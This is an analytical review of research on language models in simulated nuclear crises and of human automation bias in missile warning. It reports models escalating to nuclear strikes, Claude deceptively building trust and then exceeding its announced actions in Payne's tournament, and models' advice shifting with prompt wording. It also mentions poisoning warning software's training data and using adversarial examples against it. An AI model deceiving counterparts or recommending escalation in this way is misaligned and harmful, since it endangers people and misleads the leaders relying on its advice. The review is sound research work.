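Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. They also tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that older kinds of computer model also escalated more than human players. Some of the tendency to escalate may therefore come from how people build simulations.

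*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of people and models so far. In the study, 214 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. People and models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly in some individual actions and in overall strategy. Later researchers usually cite the study as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts, though the paper's own summary is more balanced.

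The models also did not reproduce differences between people. When the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the results did not change significantly. A real team of pacifists would presumably play differently from a team of sociopaths, so a model that gives the average expert's answer may still be a poor guide to what a particular leader will do. The study's main limitation here is that its game had no nuclear options. It is also old by the field's standards. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Stanford's 2024 simulations used early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama-2 Chat.

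### The King's College London tournament

Most of the recent headlines came from an experiment by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had far more warheads and the other had a larger army, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

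On each turn both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a number for his analysis, but the models saw only the descriptions:

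| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war |

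The study contains two figures of 95 per cent, and press reports have mixed them up. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses this figure in its headline. In 20 of the 21 games, also 95 per cent, at least one player reached level 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 per cent.

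Even the second figure counts more than nuclear explosions, because it covers every move from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950, in which no weapon is fired. A threat against cities had its full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which such a threat lacked that full effect, so the number of games with an actual strike may be slightly below 20. The simulation also raised some nuclear moves by one to three steps at random to represent accidents, and Payne's totals seem to include the raised moves. The one game that stayed below 450 must be GPT-5.2's match against itself, in which neither side went beyond a nuclear signal in 40 turns.

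Nuclear use was also mostly limited. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents that raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1000. Claude reached 450 or higher in 86 per cent of its games but never went beyond threatening cities. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for the university, that the models treated the step from battlefield weapons to attacks on cities as a firebreak, but not the first use of a nuclear weapon, where people have kept one since 1945. GPT-5.2's accidents show the risk of a firebreak so high up, since an accident can turn a more limited choice into all-out war.

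The rate also depends on whether one counts games or choices. The models made about 650 choices, and only 28 of them reached 450 with another turn still to come. Even if both players had also reached 450 on the last turn of every game, the share would be about 11 per cent. Each game involved about 31 choices, so if each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching 450, 96 per cent of games would include at least one that did. Counting by game is reasonable because a single nuclear strike is momentous, but the resulting rate cannot be compared with those from experiments that ask for one decision.

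Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. After a move at 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated 14 or 18 per cent of the time, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 7 per cent of all choices.

### Deadlines and deception

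Nine of the games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. In half of those twelve, one side won outright well before the deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 in all eight games and won six. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

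Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers human raters prefer. The training would then have made the model very reluctant to escalate, though the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, a government that tested such a model only in slow-moving crises would badly misjudge it.

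The deadline result is weaker than it looks, because the games with deadlines also had different plots. In one, Payne told both players that defeat meant the end of their political system and that "all options must be considered". In another, he told them the enemy was about to strike and success required decisive nuclear action. He concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. A final turn also removes the fear of retaliation, since the game ends before the opponent can respond.

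This kind of deadline also does not test how models decide in a hurry. Payne's models could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first, whereas a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning must think faster. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the time pressure that makes launch on warning dangerous. It is more relevant to a slow crisis in which a leader believes the last chance to avoid defeat is passing.

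Payne compared what the models announced with what they did. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle range, from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time, and opponents did not adapt even though they could see its record. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne interprets Claude's pattern as deliberately building trust and then deceiving opponents, and quotes a passage in which Claude planned to exploit an opponent's expectation of restraint. A model's written reasons do not prove what caused its choice, but an opponent would be just as surprised whatever the cause.

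Payne's most dramatic example is less clear. Near the end of one game, after many turns of restraint, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign that Gemini did not expect, and Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had exploited its reputation. But his log shows that GPT-5.2 announced escalation level 725 that turn and chose 725, before an accident raised the move to 1000. Gemini did not expect the attack because it had learned to dismiss GPT-5.2's warnings. In another game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. People make this mistake too. Jervis described leaders who took an unmistakable warning for a bluff.

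In the same tournament, Claude also showed caution that defenders of human judgement would admire. In the game where Payne told both sides that an enemy first strike was imminent, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its stated reasons were that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it was trying to avoid. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his satellites for similar reasons. In the same scenario against a different opponent, Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn.

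### A game that rewarded escalation

The scoring could also explain the results. On each turn, the player who chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear exchanges destroyed armies, but the destruction of a city did not lower a player's score. The condition for deterrence, p × C > G, needs the loss from retaliation, C, to be enormous. In Payne's game C was small, so it is not surprising that nuclear threats seldom deterred and nobody made concessions.

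Payne could reply that he had reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be, and that a human player would take the deaths into account even though the scoring did not. This is the central disagreement about the experiment. Having people play the same game could settle it, but nobody has reported doing so. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never faced the game's rules. He also allows that the historical record may make people look more restrained than they are, because we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

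Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, researchers who run war games, make a broader criticism in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that war games exist to study human judgement, so a game between models provides information about models but almost none about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to using such games to forecast wars. It matters less for deciding whether a leader should trust a model's advice, because that decision depends on how the model behaves.

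They also doubt that escalation by language models is surprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn from the threats but not the private doubts. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training models on different text and comparing them.

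### Later tests with different rules

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a long game. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and how desperate the situation sounded. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

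The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent, so it could be ranked as the most dangerous model or the most cautious depending on which recommendation is counted.

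The answers were also unstable. Only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs, although only the order of the options changed between runs. Some of the differences were small, such as threatening conventional force in four runs and using it in the fifth. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be appropriate, which their design cannot test. But it is hard to rely on an adviser whose answer changes when asked again, even if each answer sounds reasonable.

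Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed deterrence altogether. Nine models each advised a country that had nuclear weapons against one that had none. The enemy could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics, and it presented the choice as the last move of a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question. Touchent varied how badly the country needed the strike and the language of the prompt, running each combination 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which four of the models launched, first in English and then in Japanese:

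| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

To test whether the translation's wording was responsible, Touchent kept the English prompt and told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese. When the model was winning easily, it launched in 37 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent when told to reason in English. In Japanese it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike, which the prompt had not raised. This fits Panda and Reddie's idea that models reflect their training texts, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so the idea can explain only part of their behaviour.

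With no instruction about language, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs where it was winning easily. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English, which it was presumably already doing, raised the figure to 93 per cent. An official who added a harmless-looking sentence to a prompt could change a model's advice as much as a new intelligence report would.

A model's apparent aggressiveness varies between experiments. GPT-5.2, which took part in three of them, reached Payne's nuclear threshold in one of six open-ended games and in all of those with deadlines. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, but chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in at most 23 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, as Payne expected, so the figures for particular models date quickly. However, every generation so far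 has been sensitive to wording and rules.

Leo Keay built on Payne's work with more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, he reports running each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. A side usually resorted to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. The strikes were mostly limited and aimed at military targets, and the wars tended to end in stalemate or bargaining. Payne's results fit this pattern fairly well, since GPT-5.2 turned to limited strikes when it faced defeat.

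Keay adds that exercises with human players led him to the same conclusion. This agreement between people and the model is less valuable as evidence because he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, and it may have learned the pattern from these human sources. The article also doesn't report how often the simulated leaders held back.

### How people play

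*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest human war game on a related question, with 580 players. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six, which resemble a national security council arguing about what to do. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber exploit (a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command networks) and whether its own networks were vulnerable. They wanted to know whether uncertainty about technology makes leaders strike early or hold back, and whether certainty makes them aggressive.

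In the first scenario, about a third of some 115 groups put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used a nuclear weapon. In the second, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that held a cyber exploit launched a nuclear attack. The greater danger came from groups that were too confident in their exploit and targeted the enemy's nuclear forces, as one would expect from McDermott's work on overconfidence. Groups' fear about their own weaknesses did not lead to early nuclear use.

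Whether people or AI models appear more restrained depends on which experiments are compared. People look far more restrained when these figures are set beside Payne's 95 per cent, but Payne's models made about 16 choices each per game, in a contest that rewarded escalation, while the human groups responded to only one or two scenarios. Per decision, the human groups with an exploit used nuclear weapons at least as often as Payne's models, and much more often than any model in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. That comparison is no fairer than the first, because the human players faced a crisis written to test them.

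The closest human parallel to Touchent's game is the survey that asked Americans about bombing an Iranian city. Roughly half preferred the nuclear strike, against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Touchent's models ranged from never launching to always launching, so some were more restrained than the public and some less. However, the reason to strike in the survey was to save the lives of 20,000 soldiers, while in Touchent's game it was to win.

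Human war games also have weaknesses. Players are rarely heads of government, and because a simulated nuclear strike has no real consequences, they may order one out of curiosity. The games also cannot reproduce the fear of nuclear war, which is a large part of the case for trusting human judgement, from Waltz's leaders to Petrov. They will therefore make people look less careful than they would be in a real crisis if fear restrains them, and more careful if fear makes them strike first.

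### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison requires at least that people and models play the same game, with the same information, options and rules. Payne has published his code, so a team with enough willing experts could start there, preferably after changing the scoring to count destroyed cities as losses and hiding from players which turn will be the last. *Evidence of the unthinkable* describes another possible starting point, an experimental war game called SIGNAL. The paper uses the game to test whether nuclear weapons designed for limited purposes change how readily people cross the nuclear threshold, and compares their play with survey answers. Researchers could give models both the game and the survey to see whether the format affects models as it affects people.

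Recruiting enough human players is a serious obstacle. If 15 per cent of human groups and 5 per cent of model runs used nuclear weapons, researchers would need about 140 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With five people to a group, they would need 700 players, more than Schneider and colleagues recruited, and few of those players would have advised a president. Models can play thousands of times at little cost, but 1,000 runs of one prompt would mostly measure the effect of that prompt. Researchers would have to vary the wording, language and order of options, as Jensen and Touchent did, and report how much the results change.

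A third group should be people advised by a model, since that is more likely than a model in sole command. This group could do worse than people or models alone if the advice made people bolder, or better if people and models caught each other's mistakes. Whether leaders would follow such advice is a separate question from whether the advice is good.

The most important missing test is how people and models respond to warnings of attack that may be false. In almost all of these experiments, players decide whether to escalate a conflict, but much of the case for human judgement rests on people who recognised a false alarm. Researchers could show people and models a mixture of real and false warnings, with the kinds of evidence that officers had in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and record how often each retaliates after real warnings and after false ones. Both rates are needed because counting only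 the false warnings would favour a player who never retaliated.

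## When people in control stop judging for themselves

A person can hold full authority over a nuclear launch and still add no judgement of their own. This is most likely when they defer to a machine, have too little time to think, or depend on information they cannot check. These conditions reinforce one another, because an officer with two minutes to assess a warning that nobody can explain has little choice but to accept it. Each one makes a person more likely to treat a false alarm as a real attack.

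### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer reports an attack because a screen shows one, even though the radars show nothing. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It could lead a warning officer to dismiss a real attack, or to ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false.

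Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites a 1999 study in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

Similar mistakes killed three people in war in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries twice fired on friendly aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents partly to an error in an automated identification aid. The crews' organisation had made it standard practice to rely on the automated settings, so nobody corrected the error in time.

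Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small samples and civilian tasks. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so it was presumably wrong about half the time.

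Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding of a subject. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had failed all five practice rounds accepted AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had passed all five.

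These differences are modest, and the low figure for participants with the most AI background comes from few people. On an index of AI background from 0 to 1, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. Participants may also have been right to change an answer, since the advice might have been correct, so a better measure is the share of changes that were improvements. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

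Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, expected that people accustomed to relying on algorithms in daily life would be less willing than Stanislav Petrov was to question a machine. The nine-country experiment partly supports her, since deference seems to increase with a little exposure to AI but decrease with a lot.

### Cadets compared with the public

Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians because they work under pressure to act fast, or less prone because they train for such decisions. To find out, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against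 a guide.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds with wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser, human or algorithm, as for one still in testing. The level of testing made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

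This is good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, but it does not show that their training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They got 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public had answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers allowed for the difference between the two groups, although the earlier experiment would suggest it as the explanation.

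Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Both figures may be too high, because Kahn and colleagues counted participants as averse if they received correct advice and did not change their answer. The cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of their 1,180 easier rounds, or roughly 519, and the analysis covers nearly all of these (516). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with someone who was already right. If so, it also includes rounds in which wrong advice could not mislead participants because they had already made the same mistake. Cadets were more often right at first and so had more chances to be misled, so their advantage over the public may be larger than reported.

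The results apply best to warning crews, who, like the cadets, are trained and classify objects with help from software. But the experiment was easier than the crews' real task. The cadets could see the correct answer in the picture, whereas a warning officer cannot look at the missile. They also gave their own answer before hearing the advice, while an officer may see the software's conclusion first and never form an independent view. Finally, the cadets' adviser was often wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers would therefore find it harder to doubt warning software that had been right for years.

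We can infer much less from the results about a president, who is older, has probably had no comparable training and would be making the decision for the first time. Fear might make a president check the advice more carefully, but it might also make them glad to share the responsibility. RSIS's *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that people who launch a weapon will feel less pressure if AI supports the decision. That is plausible, but no experiment with cadets and aircraft pictures can test it.

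### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The crew decided the airliner was a fighter diving to attack them. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

Kania presents this as a case of too much trust in a machine. She says the ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and weapons control, identified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew did not challenge it. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, it found that the crew had misinterpreted correct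 Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The plane was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* also reports that sailors under combat pressure misread the radar data and passed false information to Rogers.

The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system, but the recorded data support its inquiry's findings. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a constant civilian identification code. It adds that the crew of a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Kahn and colleagues therefore use the case as an example of the harm people can do by rejecting a machine's correct output.

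"Rejecting" may be too strong, because nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone compared the correct altitude with their own impression and decided the computer was wrong. The sailors expected an attack and interpreted what they saw and heard accordingly, which the American government later called "scenario fulfilment". The equipment probably also contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Kania's criticism of the system's complicated interface is therefore fair, even if the computer had the right answer.

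Rogers had full authority, accurate sensors and several minutes, and he still fired at an airliner. He got the false picture from people who were closer to the data than he was. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that even after the attack, the Pentagon first told the public, wrongly, that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. A national leader would be further from the sensors than Rogers was and would rely on more people to relay the data. Trusting the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much, so a general rule to favour either people or computers would have made one of these accidents more likely.

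### How trust changes over time

Horowitz argues that trust in a new military technology often follows a cycle. Automation bias is most likely at first, when people expect more than the technology can do. Accidents and disappointments then reduce trust while the technology continues to improve, so people reject tools that would help them. Eventually, experience leads people to expect what the technology can actually do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

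His historical example of the middle stage is the American Civil War, when Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well and kept their soldiers on muzzle-loaders. This probably made the army less effective. More recently, surveys suggested that soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. In a warning centre, crews would be most likely to believe a false alarm during the first stage. During the second, they might ignore software that could have exposed the error. Horowitz adds that a little distrust could be useful in missile warning because it guards against automation bias.

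The cycle is a simplified model, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip it. Its last stage is doubtful for nuclear warning, because people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it is right and wrong, and no warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack. Crews can find out how often the software raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack. Serious false alarms are also so rare that most officers will never experience one. A software update can change how the system behaves, so that the crew's experience no longer applies. Simulations help, but they mainly teach people how the software handles simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones.

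### What deference can cost

Fewer false alarms do not necessarily make a warning system safer, because people may also become worse at catching the ones that remain. Suppose a system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and people catch 99 per cent of them. The expected number of missed false alarms is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

or one in 1,000 years. Suppose that new software makes the system seem so dependable that people catch only 80 per cent. To keep the risk at its old level, the software would have to reduce serious false alarms to one in 200 years, because

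0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001.

| Serious false alarms | Share that people catch | False alarms that people miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 99% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 years | 80% | 1 in 50 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 80% | 1 in 500 years |
| 1 in 200 years | 80% | 1 in 1,000 years |

In this example, software that made false alarms ten times rarer would still double the risk. The figures are invented, and a missed false alarm would not necessarily lead to a launch, because someone further up the chain might still catch it. The example also assumes that the remaining false alarms are as easy to recognise as the old ones, but they would probably be harder, because the software would filter out the obvious mistakes first and leave the convincing ones.

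Nobody could confirm the twentyfold improvement from experience within a reasonable time. If the true rate were one false alarm in 40 years, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 20. Crews and commanders would probably take 20 years without a false alarm as proof that the software worked, and come to trust it more than the evidence justified.

Some extra trust would be justified, though, because when false alarms become rarer, any particular alarm is more likely to be real. With the invented figures used above for Petrov's alarm, about 1 per cent of alarms were real. If there were only a twentieth as many false alarms, about 17 per cent would be. An officer would then be right to take each alarm more seriously, but about five in six would still be false, so accepting one without question would be a grave mistake.

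### Too little time

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes quick, intuitive judgement (System 1) from slower, more deliberate reasoning (System 2). Horowitz argues that speed makes decision-makers more likely to rely on System 1. Intuition can be excellent when people have made the same kind of decision many times and learned the results, but no leader has had that experience with nuclear warnings. Haste also encourages deference, because accepting a recommendation takes seconds and checking one takes much longer. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to haste.

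Even if no one puts AI into nuclear command, it could shorten the time available for judgement by making conventional war faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sensors to identify targets. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received within minutes information that used to take hours or days.

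A nuclear-armed state facing such an opponent might fear losing its leaders, command posts or missiles before it could decide anything. It could then adopt launch on warning, which would leave its leader only minutes to decide. It could also adopt pre-delegation, giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The decision might then fall to a commander who was cut off from the capital and knew only what was happening nearby. Both policies are compatible with a promise to keep a human in the loop, because a person would still make the decision.

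Horowitz also gives the opposing argument that nuclear-armed states already plan for a conventional war going badly, so they have thought about making stressful decisions with little time. On this view, even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. How much this planning helps depends on what it assumes. For example, a plan that allows a week between the first defeats and a nuclear decision may be of little use if leaders have only an afternoon.

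A more hopeful argument is that AI could give leaders extra time to consider a response. Horowitz and Chatham House both suggest it could do this by speeding up detection in early-warning systems. For an attack on the United States, detection would probably be only slightly faster, because satellites already detect large missiles almost at once and software cannot bring them into the radars' view any sooner. But AI could speed up interpreting the data and briefing the president. If it saved two minutes, a president who would have had eight minutes to decide would have ten. The benefit would be greater if software helped a crew dismiss a false alarm before it reached the president.

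It is less certain that leaders would spend the extra minutes thinking. In the war against Iran, faster targeting helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. Attacking faster is understandable in a conventional war, but it shows that armed forces can use the time they save to act sooner. An opponent's faster missiles could also take away the extra time.

Sometimes people stop checking because their superiors have decided it is unnecessary. Chatham House cites reports that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected combatants, made many errors and that operators lacked the time to verify its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training the operators to resist automation bias would not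 have solved the problem, because they were following a rule. A nuclear warning centre could have the same problem if its procedures required officers to trust the software more than its accuracy justified.

### Information that nobody can check

Even an unhurried, sceptical person needs something to check the machine's conclusion against. Chatham House distinguishes programs that follow fixed rules from neural networks, a kind of machine learning whose reasoning is hard to trace. If a rule-based program raises an alarm, an officer can look up the rule and ask whether sunlight on clouds might have triggered it. A neural network may provide only a conclusion and a confidence score. That score can be high even when the situation is unlike anything in its training data, much as the radar station at Thule reported 99.9 per cent certainty about echoes from the Moon.

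Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that when AI software explains its output, both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Tools that prompted people to verify the output independently worked better. An explanation is useful to a warning officer if it identifies something they can check, such as which sensor first reported the missile.

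Software also has little data on nuclear war to learn from. RSIS notes that nobody has used nuclear weapons in a conflict since the Second World War, and Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks. Regular missile tests and satellite launches provide many real examples of what a missile looks like in flight, but there are no examples of how a nuclear war between two modern arsenals begins. Chatham House adds that software trained on other crises might miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. People lack experience of nuclear war too, but they are more likely than software to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and to ask for help.

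Opponents can exploit these weaknesses. They might spoof a sensor with signals that imitate a missile, or poison the training data with misleading examples. Kania also warns about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a neural network misclassify them. A human check helps more against some of these methods than others. A convincing false radar signal may deceive the officer as well as the software. But if an adversarial example deceives only the software, an officer who looks at the original image could catch the mistake, while one who sees only the software's conclusion could not. Horowitz mentions that third parties might also interfere, so a false warning about one country could be the work of another.

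Horowitz responds to some of these worries by arguing that armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly. In the United States, the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its use in critical systems. This makes a government less likely to deploy obviously unreliable software for nuclear warning. But testing is less effective against a trick that an enemy keeps secret until it is used.

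Information can also be wrong without any deception. Agahi cites the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States used AI to identify targets in that war, but that alone does not establish that software selected the school. A commander who cannot check the intelligence behind a target can still authorise the strike but can contribute little judgement, whether a person or software selected the target.

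Leaders also learn about a crisis from outside the warning system, so a forgery could influence a nuclear decision without passing through any military network. Software can now produce convincing video or audio of a foreign leader announcing an attack, or pictures of an explosion that never happened. A leader who had just seen such a forgery would think war more likely and give more weight to an ambiguous warning. If the leader's advisers had all seen the same forgery, their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Forgeries could do harm even when everyone expects them, because a leader might then dismiss a genuine message from a rival that a missile launch had been an accident.

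### What strengthens judgement

Kania recommends that armed forces build several ways of checking AI-assisted surveillance against reality. A second sensor is valuable when it can fail only for different reasons from the first, which is why American planners combine infrared satellites with radars. For the same reason, two sensors provide little extra assurance if one program interprets both. People's judgement is also a better check when it is independent, so warning crews could record their own assessment before seeing the software's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would take time, but it would give officers a view of their own to defend and show their commanders how often the officers adopted the software's view instead.

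Training probably helps, although the West Point results do not prove it. People trust automation too much when it is always right, so crews should practise with software that sometimes makes convincing mistakes. They would need separate equipment for this, because a simulated attack caused the false alarm of 1979. Heads of government are harder to train because they have little time and can decline to take part. It may be more realistic to make sure someone on the emergency call knows how the software fails and can speak directly to the leader.

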